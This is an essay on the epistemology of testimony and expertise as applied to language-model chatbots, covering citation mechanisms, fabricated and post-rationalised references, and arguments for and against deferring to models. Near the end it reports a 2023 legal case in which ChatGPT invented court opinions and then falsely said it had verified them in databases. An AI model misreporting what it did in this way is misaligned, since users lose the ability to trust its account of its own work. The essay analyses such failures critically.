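# Can a language model be a credible expert or source of testimony?

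## Testimony, expertise and how a language model comes to cite a source

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer or a reference book. The chatbots answer in fluent sentences, often with citations. Whether these answers can be a credible source of knowledge, as a well-informed person's can, is a question for epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, breaks the question down by asking who is speaking when a chatbot answers, whether the speaker has to know or at least believe what it says, and whether the speaker has to be human.

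Philosophers worked out most of the available answers before chatbots existed, with human speakers in mind, so the human case comes first.

### What testimony is, and when to believe it

In philosophy, testimony is any case of one person telling something to another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines it. People learn their own dates of birth this way, along with nearly all the history and science they know. When testimony goes well, it gives the hearer knowledge or at least justified belief.

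Some philosophers want a narrower notion. C. A. J. Coady, who drew on courtroom testimony, required among other things that the speaker be competent to state the matter truly. Critics reply that an incompetent speaker still testifies, but badly. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. A speaker testifies in the first sense when she reasonably intends her words to convey some information, and in the second when a hearer reasonably takes them to convey it, whatever she intended. A machine could more easily meet the second definition, which requires no intention to inform. But that definition still requires an "act of communication", and it is debatable whether a program performs one.

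Reductionists, whose line goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Her justification then reduces to perception, memory and inference. She hears what the speaker says, remembers that people like him are usually right about such things, and infers that it is probably true. One version requires evidence that people in general tell the truth, but nobody can gather that evidence alone. To check Alice's word the hearer relies on Bill's, and to check Bill's she relies on Carly's. A more modest version requires only evidence about this speaker on this occasion. But then a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems unjustified in believing the answer, and so does a three-year-old who believes a parent, which most people find hard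 to accept.

Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. In Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and it appears to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the notebook or to believe it, and believing it would be rash.

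The notebook is probably the closest thing in the older literature to a chatbot's output: fluent English of unfamiliar origin. But people know a good deal more about chatbots than the finder knows about the aliens, including that chatbots sometimes produce references to papers that do not exist. Here the dispute between the two camps matters less than it seems to. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a voice describe the make and colour of each passing car. He may well have some right to believe the voice. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Whatever presumption he started with is gone, and only evidence about the speaker could restore it. A reader who knows about invented references is in a milder version of that position. (Reid's own ground for the presumption, that human beings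 have a natural disposition to tell the truth, does not obviously carry over to a program anyway.)

### Assurance or reliability

Philosophers also disagree about where a hearer's warrant for believing a speaker comes from. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* argues that it comes from the speaker, who assumes responsibility for the truth of a claim in telling it to someone. On this view, the hearer gains a reason for belief that is different in kind from ordinary evidence.

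A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, breaks the act of telling someone something into steps. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe what she says. She also intends the hearer to see that she is freely taking responsibility for that belief, which gives the hearer a right to complain if she is wrong or cannot back it up. The hearer's seeing this is part of what supplies the reason. For example, walking to the fridge for another beer provides evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but telling a guest that there is beer in the fridge also makes the speaker answerable for the claim.

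Lackey's objection uses an eavesdropper. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears. Only Kate received an assurance, but if she and Earl know the same things about Ben and listen equally well, it is hard to see how her belief could be any better than his. The assurance then seems to add nothing, whether the speaker is untrustworthy or someone the hearer already has reason to trust. Miranda Fricker defends the assurance view in *Group Testimony?* but concedes much of this. She holds that an assurance cannot create trust where there was none, as when a dentist starts the drill and then says he really is qualified, but that it supplies a further reason where trust is already reasonable.

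On the reviewer's reading, Moran has a different reply. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but because they can, every driver can count on most others to keep roughly to it. Similarly, Earl can rely on Ben's words because Kate could hold Ben to account for them. This is a good reply, and it makes Earl's warrant depend on someone being able to complain effectively. That condition is much easier to overlook between people than with software.

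The reviewer also points out that not every act of telling fits Moran's pattern. Small children tell adults where their toys are without committing themselves to anything. Assuring may be one of several kinds of telling.

Lackey argues that the warrant for testimony comes from the reliability of the statement. Her best-known case is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks and does not believe them, but she keeps her religion out of the classroom and teaches that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils come to know this through her reliability as a speaker, even though Stella does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

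This case has an obvious appeal for anyone who thinks a language model can pass on knowledge without having beliefs. In his review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Aaron Zimmerman (2008) finds the case convincing but resists her conclusion that words matter more than minds. He notes that speakers like Stella will probably have to meet other psychological conditions, often stricter ones, as Lackey admits. Stella understands the textbook and decides, as a matter of professional conscience, to stick to it. The example therefore shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it, but leaves open whether the speaker must meet some other psychological condition instead.

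A source also has to be reliable on the occasion in question. Sanford Goldberg imagines that Fred, who is normally truthful, makes up a story that Barney has spent all day at a stonecutters' conference. By luck, the story is true. Wilma believes Fred, as she always sensibly does, but although her belief is true, she does not know where Barney was. The case is very similar when a language model attaches an invented reference to a sentence that happens to be correct.

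### Informants and instruments

Some of what people learn from one another is not testimony. Edward Craig distinguished a good informant from a mere source of information, and Fricker develops the distinction. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources of information. So is a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, since anyone can infer the afternoon's weather from it. The friend becomes an informant when someone asks him about the weather and he answers. If he tells a companion in the hallway that he forgot the sun cream, he is an informant for the companion and a mere source for anyone who overhears him from upstairs. Both hear the same words, but his relation to each of them is different.

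According to Fricker, people merely rely on instruments but trust informants, and to trust someone is to rely on her to act competently and for the right sorts of reason. Fricker illustrates this with an example borrowed from Annette Baier, in which Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been late and perhaps annoyed, as with a slow clock. But if a neighbour had asked him the time and he had read it off a watch he knew was faulty, without warning her, he would have let her down, and she could fairly have resented it.

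Gerol Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, applies the distinction between instruments and informants to AI. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, and the belief they form by reading it is instrument-based because it rests on their reasons for thinking the device reliable. With an informant, they push back, treat a retraction as meaningful and expect consistency. Petruzella observes that people do all of this with chatbots, and that companies design chatbots to invite it. His evidence is partly introspective, as he admits, and he limits the claim to ordinary conversational use. The claim also concerns how people behave towards these systems, and people may treat an instrument as an informant. Fricker's test is whether the thing can accept responsibility for the hearer's belief, which requires a good deal more than producing an apology on request.

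### Experts and epistemic authorities

A stranger can give good directions without being an expert, but answering the kind of question people once took to a doctor seems to require more. Goldman's definition of an expert has two main parts. First, an expert holds many more true beliefs in a field, or fewer false ones, than the great majority of people. The number of true beliefs must also be substantial in absolute terms, so doing slightly better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Second, an expert has the skill to apply this knowledge to new questions. Goldman allows that this may include consulting "some external apparatus or data-banks", so an expert may look things up.

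Goldman also distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions, which bears directly on citations. The primary questions are those its researchers want to answer, such as whether salt raises blood pressure. The secondary questions concern the state of the evidence, including which studies exist, how good they are and what leading researchers make of them. An expert in the full sense has command of both. He concedes that, in a weaker sense, someone who knows the evidence and the opposing views thoroughly but reaches the wrong conclusion still counts as an expert.

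In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Michel Croce holds that the ability to contribute to the progress of a discipline makes someone an expert, and that giving laypeople information they lack is a different function. A system could be excellent at answering the public's questions and still fail Croce's test, or it could pass the test without being good at answering them.

An epistemic authority for someone is a source in a much better position than she is to get at the truth in some field. Christoph Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, insists that the gap be substantial. If one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, neither is normally an authority for the other. An authority need not be an expert. In Croce's example, a grandmother who is not an expert on fish can still be an authority for her grandchild on how they breathe. On the version Jäger favours, an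 authority must also be able and prepared to help the person who asks, so a brilliant specialist who cannot explain anything to a layperson is not an authority for that person.

Whether a language model is an expert is a different question from whether it is an authority for a particular reader. An expert in cardiology, for example, has to meet a high standard, while an authority only has to be far ahead of the reader. The second requirement is much easier to meet for most readers and most of cardiology. Philosophers also disagree about how a layperson should respond to an authority. Some say she should let its verdict replace her own reasons, which they call pre-emption. Others hold the total evidence view, which says she should add the verdict to her reasons and weigh them together.

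### How a model produces a citation

When a human expert cites a paper, readers normally assume that she has read it, that it says what she claims and that it helped form her opinion. None of this follows automatically when a model cites one. A model commonly produces a citation in one of three ways.

The simplest way for a language model to cite a source uses only its trained weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces a reference the same way it produces any other phrase, without looking anything up. If thousands of documents in the training text cite a famous paper, the most likely continuation after its first author's name is the rest of the correct reference. For an obscure paper, the weights may hold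 only the general pattern, such as surnames common in the field, journals that print such work, a plausible year and a typical title. The model may then combine these into a plausible reference to a paper that was never published.

Retrieval adds a search before the writing. The system turns the user's question into a query, a search engine returns documents, and the system adds passages from them, usually numbered, to the model's input with an instruction to cite them. The model then writes token by token as before, generating the citation markers in the same way as the rest of the text. Because the markers point to documents the system actually fetched, the model is less likely to invent a source outright. But it can still produce an answer from what it learned in training, without using a retrieved document, and then cite that document.

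Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what triggers the citation marker. They gave it simple factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far each piece shifted the model's preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence. Name matching had a large influence. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, an early part of the network marked the match, and that mark fed into the decision to cite. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. This is evidence that a model can use a rough rule to decide when to cite, separately from how it produces the answer. But the study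 tested one small model on single-fact questions, so we can infer little from it about how often this happens in large commercial systems.

A deep research agent repeats the search many times. It typically breaks the question into parts, uses what it reads to guide further searches, and then writes a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counted about 113 web addresses per query from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 41 from OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 from models with ordinary search. The additional steps also create more opportunities to introduce an error into a reference. The study's hypothesis is that an agent may combine patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible address that doesn't lead to a page, though confirming this would require access to the systems' internals.

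### Four questions about a citation

These mechanisms suggest four separate things to ask about any citation in a model's answer.

A citation is fabricated if the cited source does not exist. A dead link does not prove this, since web pages often disappear. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore looks for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and counts an address as probably invented only when the archive has no record of it.

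A citation is unsupported when the cited paper is real but does not back the claim it is attached to. Anyone with access to the paper and enough background to follow it can check this by comparing the paper with the claim.

Van Dort and Heuss distinguish the correctness of a citation, which is whether the source supports the claim, from its faithfulness, which is whether the model used the source to produce the claim. If the model reached its answer without the source and added the citation afterwards, the citation is post-rationalised. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because a model can write the same sentence with the same reference whether or not it used the source.

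A model has weighed a source if it has judged how reliable, relevant and independent the source is, and has let that judgement change its answer or its confidence in the answer. Goldman's secondary questions apply here. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's word. Similarly, ten web pages that repeat one press release add no support to it, and a long list of citations can hide the repetition.

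An invented example shows the four failures apart. The patient, the answer and all the papers are made up. A woman of fifty-two with slightly raised blood pressure asks a chatbot whether changing her diet would help. The answer has four sentences, each with a citation, and each citation fails one question. (An early failure can leave the later questions with nothing to be about, since nobody can use or weigh a paper that does not exist.)

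The woman reads in the opening sentence that eating less salt will lower her blood pressure within a few weeks, with a citation to a 2019 trial by Halvorsen and Pike. No such trial exists, and the model generated the reference from its weights. The advice may be sound, but the citation doesn't support it. If the claim about salt is true, the woman is in much the same position as Wilma listening to Fred.

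Next she reads that potassium-rich food lowers blood pressure in middle-aged women like her. The paper is real, and the model read it, drew the sentence from it and rightly took account of its careful randomised design. But every participant was a male athlete under twenty with normal blood pressure. The researchers drew no conclusion about middle-aged women, so the paper does not support the sentence as written.

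The answer then recommends a diet high in vegetables and low in saturated fat, citing a large trial in adults of about her age and condition. The trial exists and its results fully support the sentence, so she would find nothing wrong if she read the whole paper. But the model wrote the sentence from its training and only then searched for a source to cite. If the search had found a good trial with the opposite result, the model would have left the sentence unchanged.

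Finally, she reads that a daily glass of beetroot juice will lower her blood pressure by eight points. The paper exists and does report that fall in women like her, and the model took the figure from it. But the study followed eleven volunteers for two weeks with no comparison group. Nothing in the model's processing registered these limits, and the sentence is as confident as the other three. A doctor who had thought about the design would have written that one very small study found a drop, or would have left out the beetroot juice.

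## The view that a reliable model can be an authority

An authority only has to be far ahead of the person who asks, and the better defences of AI models aim at that standard. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the popular comparison between AI and human experts does not try to prove that an AI system is an expert. It tries to prove only that such a system can be a source of authority and trust. (They are answering the philosopher Boisseau, who rejects the comparison.)

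On this view, if a model answers questions in some field correctly much more often than the person consulting it would, she will end up with more true beliefs by listening to it, whatever is going on inside it.

### Authority without beliefs

On the usual account, an authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice does. Both knowledge and understanding require beliefs, so language models cannot be authorities if they have no beliefs. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald weighs this argument against the many ways in which a person consulting a model resembles a novice consulting an expert. According to Mizrahi's summary in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict. He can deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority,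 and he chooses to change the definition.

On the new account of deference, a person defers to something by treating certain facts about it as signs that a claim is true, strong enough for the person to believe the claim. With a language model, the relevant facts are its outputs, and they qualify only if they are reliably connected to the truth. Only the user, and not the model, has to believe anything.

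This view makes less of an exception for AI than it may seem to. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that Hauswald also relies on cases of deference that involve no AI, in which the source does not testify or has no beliefs. For example, a beginner picking mushrooms with an experienced picker might leave in the ground whatever he leaves. He has told her nothing and may not even know that she is watching, but she is deferring to him and is wise to do so. A sailor similarly defers to a tide table, which has no beliefs. Jäger notes that people also speak of theories, traditions and instruments as having authority, although he takes the authority of persons to be more basic because people produce all the others. Stella, the creationist biology teacher, is an authority on evolution for her pupils under Hauswald's definition, but a definition that requires an authority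 to know her subject would exclude her.

Bell objects that the definition is too broad. The rings in a tree trunk are a very good sign of the tree's age, so they would be an authority on it, and authority would be nothing more than reliability. A defender could accept that result, but a better answer is to require something that the tree lacks. Its rings settle one question, and only for someone who already knows how to read them. A person can ask a chatbot a question that nobody has asked before, in her own words, and get an answer she can understand. This is much closer to the second part of Goldman's definition of an expert, the skill of applying knowledge to new questions.

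Bell's other complaint is harder to meet. Calling humans and models by the same name does not show that what philosophers have learned about relying on human experts also holds for models. Hauswald's definition removes an obstacle, but the positive case still has to come from evidence about how reliable the models are. (Mizrahi would keep the obstacle, because he thinks that models may be "bullshit machines" and cannot answer for their outputs. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*)

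### Being of use to the person who asks

Jäger's fullest definition does include what the tree lacks. It ties authority to a given time and a given goal, such as knowledge or understanding. The source must be able and prepared to help the person reach that goal, and she must correctly believe that it can. If she trusts a charlatan, her belief is false, so the charlatan is not an authority for her.

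The reference to time also matters. Jäger repeats Linda Zagzebski's example of a doctor whose advice has always been sound, but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills daily. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. Companies replace the model behind a chatbot every few months, often without changing the product name, so last year's good record may belong to a different model.

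Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Jäger's definition and argues that some AI systems probably satisfy it. They already provide useful explanations and advice, and in certain narrow fields they make fewer errors than specialists. They also find patterns in data that no human could, which creates a gap between system and user much like that between expert and layperson. Lange even counts their opacity as a similarity to human experts, since most patients cannot follow their doctor's reasoning either.

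Lange rejects the objection that an authority must have beliefs. He finds it obvious that AI systems already serve as authorities, and concludes that any theory requiring beliefs must be wrong. This argument will not persuade anyone who finds the theory more obvious than the example. He also says little about what it would mean for a program to be "prepared" to help. Chatbots easily meet this condition if it means only that the program answers when someone asks, but if it means wanting to help, whether they meet it depends on the old dispute about their mental states.

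There is also a practical argument for laypeople to rely on a model. Specialists are scarce and expensive, and some are biased or take money from companies whose products they recommend. A chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour, for little or nothing, and asking a fifth follow-up question is no more embarrassing than asking the first. Since authority is relative to a person, a chatbot should be compared with whatever someone who cannot get an appointment would otherwise rely on, which may be a relative or her own guess. People with the least access to experts therefore stand to gain the most, though they may also be the least able to notice a bad answer.

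Lange adds that AI systems do not get tired and operate without social or economic pressures. The second claim is hard to accept as stated, because the companies that build chatbots have commercial interests and decide what the chatbots learn to do.

### The track-record argument in numbers

If a model is much more reliable than the person consulting it, what should she do with her own opinion? According to pre-emption, whose leading defender is Zagzebski, her belief should no longer rest on her own reasons, though she doesn't have to forget them. Lange calls the same rule for AI outputs "AI Preemptionism".

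Zagzebski's main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and it needs only arithmetic. Take the woman with raised blood pressure from the earlier example, and let her put a hundred yes-or-no questions about diet to a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. On her own she would be right 70 per cent of the time. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the model is no likelier to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong, and that neither of them does better when the true answer is yes than when it is no. On average, the hundred questions divide like this:

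| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 63 | 7 |
| She is wrong | 27 | 3 |

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, so she and the model agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 66 of the 100 questions. They are both right on 63 of those 66, or about 95 per cent. They disagree on the other 34, and the model is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent.

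Now suppose she wants to leave some room for her own judgement. Whatever she does, she gets 63 answers right where she and the model agree. If she always backs herself when they disagree, she adds 7 and finishes with 70. If she tosses a coin each time, she adds 17 on average and finishes with 80. If she always backs the model, she finishes with 90. Raz's point is that any policy of sometimes overruling the authority lowers her score from the authority's level towards what she would get alone.

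She would do even better if she could reliably pick out the 7 questions on which she is right and the model is wrong, but then she would be the better judge of those questions, and the model would not be her authority on them.

Arnon Keren, who defends pre-emption on different grounds, points out that she could also suspend judgement in some of the cases where she and the authority disagree. If she did so in all of them, she would hold 66 beliefs with 3 errors among them, instead of 100 beliefs with 10 errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no answer. It is probably not much worse when the question is how best to cook lentils, but it is far worse when the question is whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

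So the figures support pre-emption as a rule for choosing an answer, at least when she has to choose one, but not as a rule for how confident to be. If she lets the model's verdict replace her own view, she will be 90 per cent sure every time. She ought to be about 95 per cent sure when she had independently reached the same answer and about 79 per cent sure when she had not. She can reach those figures only by including her own view in the calculation, as the total evidence view recommends. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's more general point that an authority's verdict together with an independent reason supports a belief better than the verdict alone.

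The gain is modest in this example. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the average squared distance between a person's confidence and the truth. Hers would fall from 0.090 under pre-emption to about 0.084 with the total evidence. If she were only guessing, with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the model's answer would be 90 per cent likely to be true whether or not she agreed with it, so she should be equally confident in it on either view. Jäger accepts that pre-emption can be reasonable when someone is completely clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable, but he denies that it is part of what authority means.

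Keeping one's own reasons can also change the answer. Suppose the woman and two friends, each right 70 per cent of the time, work independently and all answer yes, while the model answers no. The chance that the three are right is then about 59 per cent, but a strict pre-emptionist would still tell her to side with the model.

All of this assumes that her errors and the model's are independent, which may well be false for language models. She may have picked up her opinions from the same websites that supplied the model's training text. In the extreme case, she is wrong on all 10 questions that the model gets wrong, and on 20 others. They then agree on 80 questions and are both right on 70 of those, or 87.5 per cent. They disagree on the other 20, and the model is right on every one. Her agreement is therefore a very slight reason to doubt the model's answer, while her disagreement is no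 reason to doubt it.

Pre-emptionists make the related argument that an authority has usually already considered the layperson's reasons, so adding those reasons to the authority's verdict counts them twice. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this precise, because a layperson who learns that an authority finds a reason convincing learns something beyond the reason itself. That seems correct when the authority is a human expert who has examined the reason, but it is much less clear when the authority is a model that has only learned from text in which the reason appears many times.

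### When to withhold deference

Lange argues that three standard objections to pre-emption in the human case are each more serious when the authority is an AI system.

Authorities do not know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight that passed a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him, but we aren't told whether the instructor knew of his calculations, which may have been good. Lange thinks a user is even more likely to assume that an AI system has considered her reasons, because its statistical success makes it look infallible.

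Pre-emption may also keep people deferring to those who mislead them. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone whose thinking was shaped by white supremacists will choose her authorities accordingly, and that pre-emption then tells her to give up the reasons that might have helped her escape. According to Lange, AI systems can produce the same effect less visibly, by influencing what users see and believe, and they do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might put a user on her guard. Jäger replies to Lackey that if an authority must in fact be in a better position, the supremacists were never authorities and the rule does not apply to them. Lange adopts such a definition, so a corrupted AI system would not be an authority either. This reply defends pre-emption as a principle, but it does not help someone who cannot tell a corrupted system from a sound one, as Jäger concedes about the human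 case.

Lange's remaining objection is that pre-emption requires people to stop relying on good reasons without getting others in return. His example is a doctor who replaces her own diagnostic reasoning with a system's verdict, without knowing which features of the case produced it. The objection fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which will give reasons for its answers. However, those reasons may not be what led to the answer, just as a post-rationalised citation doesn't show where a sentence came from.

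Instead of pre-emption, Lange proposes a version of the total evidence view in which a user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations. The first is when the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system. The second is when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, which would surely include a habit of inventing references. The third is when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. (If two independent sources are each right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is about 99 per cent likely to be right, but if they disagree, either answer is equally likely.) The fourth is when she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

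The woman with raised blood pressure could easily be in this last position. Her chatbot recommended potassium-rich food. That advice suits most people, but it could harm her if she takes a drug that makes the body retain potassium and hasn't told the chatbot. She can mention the drug and ask again, which is one of the remedies Lange suggests, so she doesn't have to choose between her own reasons and the model's. That remedy wasn't available in Bocheński's example, because the instructor had already taken off.

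The proposal is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. The user defers unless one of the four conditions holds, and Lange gives no formula for weighing the user's own reasons against the output. A more complex rule may be impractical, since few people will calculate a Brier score before asking an everyday question.

Lange thinks few current systems would earn this default deference. At a minimum, a system must have shown sustained accuracy in its field, there must be a way to check its reliability over time, and users must be able to find out when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks medical imaging systems come close if they have a well-defined task, have gone through rigorous clinical validation, and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot has no well-defined task. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, reaches a similarly restricted conclusion,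 that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier of the ordinary kind. This distinction makes sense if trust in an expert can rest on evidence about a particular field, while people trust an ordinary speaker on almost any subject without such evidence.

### What a track record can show

The 90 per cent figure used so far is an assumption. A single figure may describe a real model badly, because a model's accuracy can vary greatly between fields.

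Mathematics offers the cleanest test of what a model can do, because a program called Lean can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A person or model writes out the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language, and the proof passes only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore find out whether the result is true without trusting the model that produced it. She still has to trust Lean, which is a case of instrument-based belief, and make sure that the formal statement expresses the result in question.

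For the same reason, it is weaker evidence than it seems about whether to believe the model when no checker is available. The track-record argument needs to know how often a model's answers are right, and a list of verified proofs leaves out the failures. Imagine a system that produces a thousand attempted proofs of famous conjectures, of which one is correct. Together with Lean it would be one of the most valuable tools in mathematics. As a source whose word people took, it would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. (The ratio is invented, and real systems may do far better.)

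Checks of this kind are rarely available in medicine, so researchers compare models with doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. The doctor or model started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Experienced general doctors averaged about 20 per cent on a sample of the cases. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced, reached about 80 per cent when run inside a program that organised its questions and tests. But the doctors weren't allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, as they normally could with a baffling patient, and a generalist would normally send cases like these to a specialist. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can be far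 better than a layperson at diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it is better than a hospital.

A language model that scores highly on tests may not do as well in ordinary professional work. Lange notes that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the options, which is irrelevant to the subject. Such questions also leave out some professional tasks. A model might answer the questions well and still have trouble identifying the key findings in a set of results, or prefer its own draft to a better one by a human. Both weaknesses would concern the judgement of evidence, the topic of Goldman's secondary questions.

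A model that is usually right can also fall short of being an authority when the correct answer is easy to find elsewhere. Suppose that a chatbot is right 86 per cent of the time about how to vote. Nobody needs to be an expert to know when a polling station closes, and an official election website will usually give the answer, so the chatbot is not an authority by comparison.

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose that three quarters of the questions people ask a model are on subjects where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are on subjects where it is right 66 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but someone who is right 70 per cent of the time on the weaker subjects would do slightly better there by ignoring it. The model's answers on those subjects may be just as fluent as its others.

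## The view that a model is neither a testifier nor an expert

The case for treating a model as an authority rests almost entirely on how often it is right. Other philosophers think accuracy cannot settle the matter. They argue that a doctor who answers a patient's question knows something, means what she says and understands her subject, while a language model does none of this, however good its answers are. Their arguments vary a good deal in quality, and in how much difference they would make to someone who only wants an answer to a practical question, such as whether to eat less salt.

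### No beliefs, no testimony

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who tells him they are from Vermont. He believes it, taking for granted that the student knows where they are from and is being sincere. Neither assumption, he argues, makes sense for a chatbot. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Trusting someone's testimony means presuming that the speaker knows what she says and says it sincerely.
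2. Knowledge requires belief, and so does sincerity, since a sincere speaker's words have to match what she believes.
3. Chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense.
4. So a chatbot has neither knowledge nor sincerity, and nobody can trust it in the way people trust a human testifier.

Magnus refers readers to Ori Freiman for a longer version. But in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), Freiman also sees talking devices as a challenge to theories of knowledge that assume a human speaker.

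The most obvious objection is to the claim that chatbots have no beliefs. Magnus says this depends partly on what belief is, a question he does not try to settle, and he leaves the burden of proof with anyone who disagrees. Suppose a belief is just an internal state that tracks how things are and guides what a system does. A model might have such states, and its output might sometimes depart from them, for instance if it agreed with a user's mistake on a question it would otherwise get right. Its speech could then differ from its beliefs, and sincerity requires that possibility. Still, few people would call a system sincere just because its output matched its internal states, so the objection only partly succeeds.

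A better reply does not appeal to beliefs. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) compare an airport announcement read out by an employee with the same announcement made by a computer over the same loudspeaker. In both cases, passengers learn that their gate has changed, seemingly for the same reason. Freiman and Miller name four relevant differences between humans and devices, but they allow that a device can testify in a qualified sense under some conditions. On this reply, what matters to a passenger is whether the announcement reliably reflects the airport's information. Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher who does not believe what she teaches, partly supports this reply.

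The reply seems right about knowledge, though Magnus can still say that a passenger who misses her flight can sensibly feel let down by an employee but not by a loudspeaker. He believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and that trust doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. But he also asks whether a chatbot's output deserves even that much trust, and he needs a different argument to show that it might not.

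### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical meaning: speech that someone produces without any concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't bother. Magnus is one of several writers who apply the term to chatbots, and his argument has these steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whatever produced it had no concern for whether it was true.
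2. Nothing can have that concern unless it represents the world, as well as the way people talk about the world.
3. A chatbot has a model of discourse and no model of the world.
4. So everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, including the sentences that happen to be true.
5. A source that produces only bullshit cannot be an authority.

Telling the chatbot to answer truthfully doesn't help, in his view, because the instruction only adds more words to the prompt.

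He illustrates the point with a hypothetical language model that is trained on transcripts of chess games, along with commentary and fans' chatter, and then asked to play. It may play decently for a while. But it represents the rules of chess alongside everything people say about chess, so it will sometimes make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of moving a piece. A program with the board and the rules built in would play better.

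The usual reply is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) on the board game Othello. They trained a GPT model, the kind behind ChatGPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. The model, Othello-GPT, became good at proposing legal moves, and the researchers found that its internal activity encoded which pieces stood on which squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the proposed moves changed to fit that position. Othello-GPT had acquired what looks very much like a model of the game from strings of symbols alone.

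Magnus accepts the result but denies that it applies to chatbots. Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's suggested move will also reflect debates about the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play. He therefore argues that any model of the board inside a chatbot is only a "virtual model inside its model of all of discourse".

Magnus concedes more here than he seems to. He began by claiming that a chatbot represents only discourse, and he now claims that its representation of the board is not isolated from everything else it has learned. But a human player's grasp of Othello isn't isolated either, since the same brain holds whatever she remembers of Shakespeare's play. Only tests can show how often the other knowledge interferes, which is what matters. Magnus thinks some conversations will inevitably lead a chatbot astray. He is probably right, but "some"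 could mean one conversation in three or one in a million.

Magnus can point to a real case from 2023, in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the opinions existed, its answer was that it had verified them in legal databases, although it had no way to search any. Magnus expects such failures because only a difference in numerical weights separates a real quotation from other plausible text in the system.

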